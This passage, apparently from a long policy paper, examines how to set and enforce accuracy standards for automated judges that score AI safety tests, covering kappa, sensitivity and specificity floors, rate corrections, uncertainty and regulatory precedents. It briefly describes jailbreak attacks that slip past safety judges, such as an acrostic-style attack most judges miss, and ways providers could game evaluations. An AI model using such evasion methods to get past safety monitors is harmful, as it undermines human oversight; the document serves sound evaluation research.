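| 1% | 0.14 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.43 | 32% |
| 10% | 0.59 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 69% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 90% |

A provider could therefore pass by adding failures to its reference set. A standard could prevent this by fixing the share of failures, but kappa would still not show which kind of error the classifier makes. Suppose a second classifier catches only 25 of the 50 real failures and wrongly flags five safe responses. Its kappa is 0.61, so it passes the memo's mark, while the first classifier does not pass even though it misses only five failures.

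There is little justification for the figure of 0.60. In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed labels for ranges of kappa: 0 to 0.20 is "slight" agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They offered no evidence for the boundaries. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how far surgeons agree on shoulder fractures, uses the scale but calls its categories arbitrary. On this scale 0.60 is the top of "moderate". The memo also calls it "moderate", but Failure-First's separate report on evaluator governance calls it "substantial".

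The memo also predicts that model judges will pass, but it does not test any. The prediction is based on the internal consistency of the memo's reference judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku has not been compared with human labels, so it does not yet meet the memo's own requirement for a validated reference.

### Measures that keep the two errors apart

Some researchers replace kappa with measures that are less affected by rare categories. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because one answer dominates its validation sets, and instead reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For a yes-or-no judgment, PABAK is 2pₒ − 1 (*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, 2026), so the 90% classifier scores 0.80 however common failures are.

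PABAK and AC1 can be useful for describing how far annotators agree, but they would be a bad basis for a pass mark. If 5% of responses are failures, a classifier that flags nothing agrees with the labels 95% of the time. It scores 0.90 on PABAK and 0.95 on AC1, higher than the classifier that works (0.80 and 0.88).

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues that agreement is the wrong thing to measure once trusted labels exist. It recommends Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Neither depends on how common failures are. On a set that is half failures, kappa and J are equal. J is also the fraction of the true difference between two systems that appears, on average, in their reported failure rates. If the true rates differ by 10 points and J is 0.6, the reported rates will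 differ by 6 points on average.

Collot and colleagues give an example of two judges assessing 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations. Judge A catches 63 violations and wrongly flags 133 safe responses. Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. B scores higher on accuracy and kappa (0.42 against 0.38), but A scores higher on J (0.61 against 0.49). Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, but this is less clear than they suggest, because A's extra false alarms add random noise to the reported rate. With that noise included, the two judges are about equally good at detecting a difference between systems with failure rates near 8%, and B is slightly better when failures are rarer. In a simulation, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy picked the one that ranked systems best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. But the simulated failure rates ran from 1% to 50%, so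 most were far above the rates that matter for a 5% limit.

A single score also lets a low rate of one error offset a high rate of the other. A classifier with 99% sensitivity and 71% specificity has the same balanced accuracy as one with 85% of each. Collot and colleagues want one number because two can leave it unclear which judge is better. A standard only has to accept or reject judges, not rank them, so it can require separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity.

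Precision is useful to people who reread flagged responses because it shows how much of their time false alarms will take. A precision floor needs a stated failure rate, and it also implies a trade-off between false alarms and caught failures. At a failure rate of 5%, precision exceeds 50% only if sensitivity is more than 19 times the false positive rate. *Detection of MCM5 as a novel non-invasive aid*, a study of a cancer test, uses a general form of this rule. For a test to be worthwhile, the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate must exceed (1 − *p*)/*p* × *r*, where *p* is how common the disease is and *r* is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of finding a case. A 50% precision floor is therefore right only if the harm of a false alarm equals the benefit of catching a failure.

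Floors also need to apply to each category of harm separately. The evaluators in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 11.4% of real failures on cyber requests and 33% on biology requests. If a test contained 200 cyber failures and 20 biology failures, their pooled sensitivity would be about 87%, so they would meet a pooled floor of 85% despite missing a third of the biology failures.

### Seven judges on a Chinese safety test

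*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single score can leave out. Its benchmark, C-SafeQA, contains 538 risky requests in Chinese and 8,877 disguised versions made with 21 methods. Four models answered every request, and seven automated judges assessed the answers. The table gives the results for the disguised requests, with kappa calculated here from the published rates.

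| Judge | Sensitivity | Safe responses flagged | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 56% | 0.49 |
| MD-Judge | 47% | 8% | 60% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" as safe | 45% | 7% | 63% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" as unsafe | 60% | 15% | 50% | 0.42 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43% | 8% | 57% | 0.39 |
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 65% | 0.26 |
| NeMo Guard | 26% | 6% | 53% | 0.25 |
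| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | 14% | −0.14 |

None of the judges would reach the memo's pass mark. About 20% of the responses were unsafe, so a judge that flagged nothing would have been right 80% of the time. WildGuard's accuracy was only slightly higher, at 82%. Qwen3Guard can label a response "disputed". Counting those labels as unsafe raises its sensitivity by 15 points and doubles its false alarms, but barely changes its kappa.

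Based on these results, Yang and colleagues suggest a minimum report for any safety judge. It should give the judge's sensitivity, false positive rate and precision, explain how the tester counted disputed verdicts, and state how many of the judge's outputs the tester could convert into a verdict. (The researchers could not convert 625 of NeMo Guard's outputs.) It should also show how often the judge disagreed with the reference labels for each category of harm and each type of attack.

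The breakdown by attack is the most valuable part because an average over all 21 attacks would hide two weaknesses. In one attack, the model has to write lines whose first characters spell out a harmful phrase. About 70% of the answers were unsafe, but no judge caught more than 14% of the unsafe ones. In three role-playing attacks, PolyGuard wrongly flagged nearly every safe response.

The judges may be somewhat better than the table suggests. Three other models supplied the first reference labels and a fourth settled their disagreements. Experts checked only a sample, from 20% of unanimous cases to 80% of those where all three models differed, so errors the models shared could remain in the labels. The policy is also strict enough to treat a faithful translation of a sentence praising smoking as unsafe, so a judge that passes the translation may be applying a different policy rather than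 making a mistake.

The proposed report would satisfy the looser kind of minimum standard because it discloses the classifier's errors. It sets no pass mark. A standard that adopted the report should also require it to include the number of labelled failures used to calculate each rate.

### Agreement between two classifiers

Classifiers can agree because they make the same mistakes, but under the memo's two-method rule their agreement counts as evidence that they are right. In C-SafeQA's first-character attack, any two of the judges must both have missed at least 72% of the unsafe responses.

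*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this effect on three sets of language problems, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each problem had labels from 100 people. Nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. On the main set, all nine gave the same answer to 319 problems and were right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99%. By Kohli's formula, two judges with the study's average correlation are worth about 1.4 independent votes.

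The problems were not about safety, and Kohli deliberately included many that people disagreed on, so some of the "errors" were defensible readings. Even so, the panel's majority vote beat the best single judge on only one of the three sets, and by only 0.2 points.

The rule's cutoff of 0.40 makes the problem worse because it can reject the independent methods the rule calls for. Suppose two classifiers each have 90% sensitivity and specificity and make their errors independently. If 5% of responses are failures, kappa between the classifiers is only 0.25, so the result would count as unreliable under the memo. Two copies of one bad classifier would have a kappa of 1 and pass.

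A second classifier is still worth running, because people can then review the responses on which the two disagree. The tester should also run both on the labelled set and count the failures that both missed.

Agreement on overall scores is even weaker evidence. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, tested 121 models on 46 safety, security and privacy tests, grouped into nine areas called services. They report "near-perfect agreement" between two general-purpose judges, GPT-oss-120B and Gemma3-27B, based on a correlation of 0.985 between the judges' scores for each service.

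This correlation is good evidence that the broad comparison of models does not depend on which of the two judges scored it. It doesn't show that either judge was right, because the check used no human labels. It also doesn't show that the judges agreed on individual responses, or even on the failure rate. If one judge reported failure rates of 1%, 2% and 3% for three systems and the other reported 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation would be 1, but all three systems would meet a 5% limit under the first judge and miss it under the second. Correlation also tends to be high when scores vary widely, and the published scores range from 2.6 to 99.5.

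Failure-First's governance report describes a similar case. Two small judges both gave an attack success rate of 72.4% on 58 responses but agreed on only 32% of the individual cases. With identical rates of 72.4%, they must have agreed on whether the attack succeeded in at least 45% of cases, so the 32% figure must also reflect disagreements over finer verdicts, such as full or partial compliance. The judges could still have disagreed about success in up to 55% of cases despite their identical totals.

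### From a decision to a pass mark

Medical researchers often use the cost of a test's errors to work out how accurate it must be. *Cost-effectiveness of cerebrospinal biomarkers for the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* values avoiding a missed diagnosis at $9,954 and avoiding a false diagnosis at $11,345. It then maps the combinations of sensitivity and specificity that would make a test better value than no test, at four prevalence levels from 7.5% to 30%.

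Suppose a safety standard allows a system on the market if the failure rate measured by a classifier is at most 5%. Missed failures can lead the regulator to approve a system whose true rate is above the limit, and false alarms can lead it to reject one whose true rate is below it. No classifier can prevent every wrong decision about systems very close to the limit, so the regulator has to decide how far from the limit a mistake becomes unacceptable.

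The losses from wrong approvals and wrong rejections determine how far from the limit a regulator should tolerate each. Suppose the loss grows in proportion to the distance between the true failure rate and the limit, and each percentage point adds three times as much loss for a wrong approval as for a wrong rejection. A regulator that can tolerate wrongly rejecting systems up to 3 points below the limit should then tolerate wrongly approving them only up to 1 point above it. With a 5% limit, the test must therefore reject any system with a true failure rate of 6% or more and approve any with a rate of 2% or less.

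Two floors follow. Let *L* be the limit, *H* the rate at which the test must reject and *G* the rate at which it must approve. To reject a system at *H* even if there are no false alarms, the classifier needs

sensitivity > *L* / *H*

To approve a system at *G* even if the classifier catches every failure, it needs

1 − specificity ≤ (*L* − *G*) / (1 − *G*)

| Which mistake costs more | Must reject at | Must approve at | Sensitivity floor | Specificity floor |
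|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong approval, three times as much | 6% | 2% | 83.3% | 96.9% |
| Neither | 7% | 3% | 71.4% | 97.9% |
| Wrong rejection, three times as much | 8% | 4% | 62.5% | 99.0% |

The sensitivity floor is deliberately designed so that false alarms don't make up for missed failures. A classifier that misses many failures can still report a high enough failure rate if it also flags many safe responses, but nobody should rely on the two errors cancelling out, especially when the next system may produce a different mix.

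The 90% classifier from the earlier example would fail all three specificity floors. At a 5% failure rate, a classifier that exactly meets any of the three pairs of floors has a kappa of about 0.66 or 0.67. It would pass the memo's mark, and its kappa would not show which mistake the regulator most wanted to avoid.

These floors ignore sampling error, so a real test needs some margin above them. They also assume that the regulator uses the reported rate without correcting it. A tester that corrects the rate for known errors could accept a lower specificity.

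Current classifiers fall short of these levels, but not hopelessly. On the harder set in Mu's comparison, the best scorer, JADES, caught about 92% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged about 4% of unsuccessful ones. It would pass every sensitivity floor in the table but miss every specificity floor, the lowest only narrowly.

### One number for every test, or several

Assessors can apply a universal threshold consistently, buyers can understand it, and providers can't lower it by making convenient assumptions about costs. Failure-First adds that regulators can correct a badly chosen threshold later, whereas without one, a judge with 15% accuracy could be used in regulatory work.

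Its governance report does not go as far as a single number. It proposes three levels, depending on how people will use the result.

| Use of the result | Accuracy | Kappa | Labelled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 50% | 0.20 | 30 |
| Published benchmarks and marketing | 70% | 0.40 | 50 |
| Regulation and insurance | 85% | 0.60 | 100 |

Requiring more reliability when more depends on the result is sensible, but the thresholds have a weak basis. The 70% pass mark is roughly what the project's best small judge scored on only 20 responses, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The same judge wrongly flagged 12 of 39 answers to harmless requests. An AI agent wrote the report, which acknowledges that the thresholds do not come from an analysis of acceptable error rates and need wider consultation.

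The accuracy marks also add little protection. At a 5% failure rate, a classifier that flags nothing would be 95% accurate and pass all three, and only the kappa mark would keep it from qualifying for regulatory use. At that rate, a sample of 100 responses would contain only about five failures, too few to estimate sensitivity well. The report calls for samples that include every type of verdict, with precision and sensitivity published for each. Those figures are more useful than the overall marks, but the report sets no minimum for precision or sensitivity.

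The main argument against a universal number is that the right floors depend on the limit and the harm. Suppose the limit for help with biological weapons is 0.1%, and the test must reject at 0.12% and approve at 0.04%. The sensitivity floor is still 83.3%, but the classifier can wrongly flag only about six in every 10,000 safe responses. Few classifiers could meet that standard, so people would have to reread the flagged responses. In medicine, *Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients* likewise explains that tests need higher sensitivity where a disease is common and higher specificity where it is rare. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a study of tuberculosis testing, recommends that testing policies account for the disease and population in each setting.

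The better approach is to standardise the method and let the numbers vary. The standard would contain the two formulas, and the regulator, not the provider, would set the limit and the tolerated margins for each class of harm. A low minimum sensitivity and specificity, common to all classes, could also exclude classifiers that are useless for any purpose.

Such floors would make the memo's keyword ban mostly unnecessary. Failure-First's keyword classifier, with a false positive rate of about 73% in the wider count, would fail any reasonable specificity floor. The ban would also exclude some good keyword rules. If a test plants a secret code in the system's instructions and counts a failure only when the code appears word for word in a response, searching for the code is an excellent classifier. Yet the ban would permit the ForbiddenQuestions judge because it is a language model, even though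 it marks almost any answer as unsafe.

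## Correcting the reported rate and stating its uncertainty

A classifier that meets its sensitivity and specificity floors still makes errors, which distort the reported failure rate. A tester who has measured the classifier's error rates can correct for them with a single formula. But the corrected rate is much less certain than it looks, so a standard also has to specify how to calculate that uncertainty and how to account for it when deciding whether a system passes.

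### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The formula in the first worked example turns a true failure rate into a reported one. A tester needs to go the other way. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the solution in 1978, for screening tests that estimate how common a disease is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by rearranging the earlier formula, which gives

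true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flagged 14% of 1,000 responses. The formula gives (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%, which is the true rate. The numerator removes the 10% of responses that this classifier would flag even if the system never failed. Dividing by the denominator, Youden's J, scales the remainder back up.

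### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The tester only has estimates of the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, and any error in them carries over into the corrected rate. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise the usual form of the correction for treating both figures as certain. The variance formula that Edwards and colleagues give avoids this. Let *r* be the reported rate, *p* the corrected rate, *a* the sensitivity and *b* the specificity. With *n* test responses, *S* labelled safe responses and *F* labelled failures,

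variance = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*S* + *p*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*F*] / (*a* + *b* − 1)²

Suppose people labelled 200 safe responses and 200 failures to measure the classifier in the example. The three terms in the square brackets are then as follows.

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 test responses | 0.14 × 0.86 / 1,000 | 0.000120 |
| 200 labelled safe responses | 0.95² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 200 | 0.000406 |
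| 200 labelled failures | 0.05² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 200 | 0.000001 |

They add up to 0.000528. Dividing by 0.8² gives a variance of 0.000824, so the standard error is its square root, 2.87 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 5%, or about 0% to 10.6% after cutting off the negative part. The uncorrected interval, 11.8% to 16.2%, is narrower but does not contain the true rate.

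More than three-quarters of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled safe responses, so running more prompts hardly helps.

| Test responses | Labelled safe responses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 0% to 10.6% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0% to 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.9% to 8.1% |

Edwards and colleagues give a real example of the same problem. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but its standard error is large, at 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the study that validated the test included only 32 people without HIV.

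A tester with a fixed labelling budget can therefore narrow the interval by choosing how many safe responses and how many failures to label. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule that suggests labelling about six safe responses for every failure in the example. With 400 labels in total, this lowers the upper end of the interval from 10.6% to 9.7%. The rule can't determine the split alone, because the tester still needs enough labelled failures to show that the classifier meets its sensitivity floor.

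The simple interval used here is good enough for planning, but a standard should require a better one. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, intervals based on Rogan and Gladen's normal approximation perform poorly. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. In their simulations, it contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. For the example with 200 labelled safe responses, the adjusted interval runs from 0% to 10.2%.

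Another option is the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on thousands of random resamples of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it for a judge that compared comments on scientific papers, and resampled whole papers because comments on the same paper are related. A safety tester could resample whole requests for the same reason.

### When the correction fails

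The formula assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates in the test as on the labelled set. If its specificity is 90% on the labelled set but 88% in the test, it flags 15.9% of the test responses, and the correction gives 7.4% instead of the true 5%. If specificity in the test is 92%, the correction gives 2.6%. The confidence interval doesn't allow for this, because it covers only random sampling error. A two-point change in specificity is also small compared with the differences between attacks, models and topics in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

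A different mix of easy and hard responses can alone change a judge's sensitivity. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) examined ten harmful responses that a first judge had confidently passed. Two much stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one of the ten. GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the nine harmful responses on which the first judge was unsure. The samples are small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A labelled set with too few hard cases would make the judge's sensitivity look far higher than it is in the test.

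The corrected rate is sometimes impossible. If a classifier with 90% specificity flags 8% of the test responses, for example, the corrected rate is −2.5%. A slightly negative rate can arise by chance, but Edwards and colleagues explain that it may also mean the labelled set does not match the test. The tester should report the negative figure rather than just replace it with zero.

The correction is also useless for a classifier close to chance. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, Youden's J is only 0.2, and the interval in the example runs from 0% to about 41%. Some safety judges are worse than this on some attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how often the judge JailJudge scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one, where 50% is chance. For responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the figure ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

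Comparisons between systems are the least reliable, because the classifier may be better at scoring one than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw scores from one judge put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. One set of error rates could not fit both models because the judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

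Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference with its own interval. An interval that includes zero does not prove that the systems can safely share error rates. In mathematics, the two models were almost equal and the intervals included zero, but the shared correction still showed a clear difference. A provider that claims its new model is safer than the old one therefore needs labelled responses from both.

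### Combining a few human labels with many automated scores

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes a different approach. People label a random sample of the system's responses, the classifier scores the same sample, and the tester subtracts the average error from the classifier's result on the full test:

estimated rate = share flagged in the test − (share flagged in the sample − share of real failures in the sample)

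Suppose the classifier flags 14% of 1,000 test responses as failures. People label a separate random sample of 400 responses and find 20 failures (5%), while the classifier flags 56 of the same 400 (14%). The classifier overstates the failure rate by 9 points on the sample, so the tester subtracts 9 points from the 14% test result and gets 5%.

A refinement called PPI++ reduces the weight of the classifier's scores when they are noisy:

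estimated rate = share of real failures in the sample + λ × (share flagged in the test − share flagged in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the classifier. The tester chooses λ to minimize the variance, which gives λ ≈ 0.23 in this example. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction with large samples. Its variance formulas give these intervals for the example.

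| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.4% to 9.6% |
| PPI | 1.3% to 8.7% |
| Human labels alone | 2.9% to 7.1% |
| PPI++ | 3.1% to 6.9% |

The 400 human labels alone do better than two of the methods that also use the classifier, and PPI++ improves on them only slightly. Lee and colleagues work out when human labels alone do better than the Rogan–Gladen correction. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the correction beats the same number of human labels used alone only for failure rates between about 17% and 83%, even with unlimited automated scores. At a failure rate of 5%, both would have to be about 96% for the correction to do better. They used Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, to check whether seven judges were accurate enough. None was, though one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

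The classifier can still tell people where to look. If people again labelled 400 responses, but chose all 140 flagged in the original test and a random 260 of the 860 that passed, the interval would be roughly 3.5% to 6.5%. This range is approximate because the 260 would contain only one or two missed failures. When failures are rare and the classifier is mediocre, this seems the best use of the labelling budget.

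Lee and colleagues still prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction to PPI because they make a different assumption about where the labels come from. PPI gives a biased result if failures are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the test. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows for this difference, provided the classifier's error rates are the same in both, so a tester can add extra failures to the labelled set or reuse it for another test. A tester who can label a random sample of the test should use PPI++. One who must rely on an existing labelled set needs the Rogan–Gladen correction and evidence that the error rates still apply.

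Neither method corrects adequately for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 15 points when the true lead was 4.8, and the interval excluded that value.

The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that statistical tests on raw judge scores report too many differences that aren't real. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant. Arawjo's free software, evalstats, applies PPI to nine common tests and does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

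Arawjo also suggests quickly checking whether a judge is worth using by squaring the correlation between its scores and people's. The result should be at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The classifier in the running example gets about 0.25, which fits the small gain from PPI++.

A tester can also let the judge decline to answer. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge first searches the web and, if still uncertain, passes the case to a person. The method uses human-labelled examples to set the uncertainty cutoff so that, with high confidence, the share of wrong verdicts stays below a chosen level. For safety tests, this guarantee has the same weakness as plain accuracy, because a judge can miss every failure and still stay below that level if failures are rare. Confident misses like those in *Jev-as-a-Reward* would never reach a person, because the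 judge passes on only the cases it is uncertain about.

### NIST AI 800-3 and the choice of target

An interval also depends on what the tester is trying to estimate. NIST's *New Report* introduces NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, which distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a test's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions, and its interval is wider because the test contains only some of them. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

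A safety limit makes most sense for the wider population of requests, since attackers will not restrict themselves to the provider's prompts. Choosing this population adds considerable uncertainty when a test repeats its requests. Suppose the 1,000 responses come from 100 requests with ten responses each, and the classifier's verdicts on responses to the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 responses then estimate the rate on new requests only about as precisely as 180 independent responses would. The interval around the reported 14% widens from about 2 percentage points either side to about 5, before any correction for classifier error.

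NIST demonstrates a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On results from 22 language models, it gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages did. It requires more assumptions about the data, some of which testers can check, and NIST wants evaluators to disclose them. The method can also reveal badly designed questions. NIST demonstrated it on three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, which are scored mostly by comparing answers with a key, so a safety tester would still have to add a correction for the classifier's errors.

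### Writing a probabilistic threshold

Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires "probabilistic thresholds" without defining them. A standard could define one as follows:

*The system meets the limit only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its true failure rate is below the limit. The bound must allow for classifier errors and for the limited size of both the test and the labelled set.*

The upper bound is the corrected rate plus 1.645 standard errors, rather than 1.96, because only the upper side matters. In the example with 2,000 labelled safe responses, the bound is 7.6%, so the system would fail a 5% limit although its corrected rate is exactly 5%. This is intentional, because a rule based on the corrected rate alone would pass about half of all systems whose true rate was exactly at the limit, while the upper-bound rule passes about one in 20.

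*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test that does nearly the same thing. The test converts the limit on real failures into a limit on flagged responses, then lowers that second limit to allow for uncertainty in both samples. With a 5% limit on real failures, the classifier in the example and 200 labelled failures, the paper's formula gives these results.

| Test responses | Labelled safe responses | System passes if the classifier flags fewer than | Chance that a system with a 2% failure rate passes |
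|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 10.2% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 11.9% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 12.8% | 95% |

With the smallest labelled set, even a system that never failed would pass only slightly more than half the time. This penalises good systems for weak measurement, but providers can fix that by labelling more responses or using a better classifier. A rule that ignored uncertainty would reward them for doing neither. Providers could also have people label 400 random responses and ignore the classifier. A system would then pass with up to 12 failures, and one with a true failure rate of 2% would have about a 94% chance of passing.

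Feng and colleagues note that their approximation may be inaccurate when failures are very rare or the labelled set is tiny, and suggest exact methods for those cases.

The rule also has to cover repeated tests. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests, and a provider could report only the best result. The standard should therefore require providers to disclose every run and explain why they left any out of the reported result.

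### What the test report should contain

A reader needs enough detail to recalculate the result. The items below draw partly on Fiedler's checklist for reporting judge-based results.

| Item | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Decision rule | Limit, confidence level and the date when the provider fixed them |
| System | Model version, system prompt and safeguards |
| Inputs | Number of separate requests, responses per request, attacks used and the wider population they represent |
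| Classifier | Version, full prompt, cutoff and treatment of uncertain or unscorable responses |
| Labelled set | Definition of a failure, choice of responses, labellers' expertise and agreement between them |
| Classifier errors | Numbers of failures caught and missed, and of safe responses passed and flagged, with intervals for sensitivity and specificity |
| Breakdown | The same four numbers for each system compared and each language, harm or attack about which the provider makes a claim |
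| Failure rate | Reported rate, corrected rate, method of correction and its assumptions |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval and the sources of error it covers |
| Result | Upper bound, and whether it is below the limit |
| Other runs | Results of every earlier run of the test on this system |

The provider should also keep every response, with the classifier's verdict and any human label.

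## Making the standard binding

A decision rule and a reporting format are binding only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. Legislators have limited test error in other fields, sometimes with exact figures, and drafters of an AI standard can follow those examples.

### Diagnostic tests

The closest model is EU law on tests for serious infections. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) sets common specifications for tests for HIV, hepatitis, COVID-19 and several other conditions. For many of these tests, it sets the required accuracy and the number of samples the manufacturer must use to demonstrate it.

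| Test | Positive samples | Must detect | Negative samples | Minimum specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV antibodies, laboratory | 400 HIV-1 and 100 HIV-2 | All | 5,000 blood donors | 99.5% |
| HIV antibodies, rapid | 400 HIV-1 and 100 HIV-2 | All | 1,000 blood donors | 99% |
| COVID-19 antigen, laboratory | 100 | More than 85% | 300 | More than 99% |
| COVID-19 antigen, rapid | 100 | More than 80% | 300 | More than 98% |

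The sample sizes matter as much as the percentages. A test that detects all 400 HIV-1 samples has a sensitivity of at least 99.3%, with 95% confidence. A rapid COVID-19 test that detects 81 of 100 samples passes too, but its true sensitivity could be as low as about 73%. The Commission therefore used the same method for both diseases but set very different limits. The earlier section on pass marks recommends this approach for different classes of harm.

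The regulation also sets rules for choosing samples. The HIV samples must include at least three of every available HIV-1 subtype. Negative samples must come from the kind of people who will take the test. The manufacturer must also include samples likely to cause false alarms, such as those from people with related infections, with at least 100 for a laboratory HIV test and 50 for a COVID-19 antigen test. For a safety classifier, the equivalent would be long, polite refusals and harmless answers on alarming subjects. If two methods give different results for a sample, the manufacturer must resolve the discrepancy as far as possible by using another test, reviewing the patient's diagnosis or testing a later sample.

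Manufacturers can depart from the specifications if they show that their own solution is at least as safe and performs at least as well, according to the European Commission's *Common specifications* page. The industry association MedTech Europe objected to the draft because some of the samples were very hard to find, but MedTech Dive reports that the Commission kept the disputed parts.

### Water meters

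Recital 74 of the AI Act names two directives on legal metrology, the law on measuring instruments, and calls on the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for AI (European Commission, *Recital 74*). It does not extend the directives' error limits to AI tests.

One of the two, the European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU* (2014), allows a water meter an error of 2% at normal flow (3% if the water is hotter than 30°C) and 5% at low flow. The meter must also not "exploit" this allowance "or systematically favour any party", so a meter built to always read 1.9% too high would break the rule even though it is within the limit. An AI standard needs a similar clause, because otherwise a provider with several acceptable judges could pick the one that misses the most failures.

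The directive's general requirements would also suit a model judge. Differences between repeated measurements of the same thing must be small compared with the permitted error. Manufacturers must identify and secure any software critical to the measurement, and evidence of interference must remain available for a reasonable time. For a judge, that software would include the prompt and the cutoff. A notified body takes part in every assessment procedure open to a water-meter manufacturer, whereas most providers of high-risk AI systems assess their own systems.

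### The UK standard for detecting illegal content

The UK's Online Safety Act is more relevant because it covers classifiers of online content. It lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a platform to use accredited technology to find terrorism content or child sexual abuse material. The technology must meet minimum accuracy standards that a minister approves. The government published these standards on 4 September 2026 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*.

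Ofcom's draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (May 2026) recommends that an assessor ask the developer a series of questions and give each answer 5 points for robust evidence, 1 for evidence with notable limitations and 0 for missing or misleading evidence. The developer would need at least 80 out of 100 for performance metrics, 40 for every other objective, 60 for each of four broader principles, and 60 overall.

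A score of 80 is a grade for the developer's evidence, not an accuracy of 80%. If the section on performance metrics had five questions, a developer could get no points for one of them and still pass. The draft correctly defines the false positive rate as a share of all harmless items and expects developers to measure it, but sets no maximum. It also expects them to compare the technology's output with expert human judgement where possible. The draft is therefore a binding version of the looser kind of minimum standard, in which a developer has to check its classifier and show the results to the regulator.

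Ofcom had considered going further. Its *Technology Notices consultation* proposed an audit for every product and, as a possible second stage, independent tests. Ofcom's annexes listed the metrics that would have thresholds in these tests, including plain accuracy. Accuracy would have been a poor choice because Ofcom expected most of the content on a real platform to be harmless, so a tool that flagged nothing would be highly accurate. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom decided against making independent tests mandatory.

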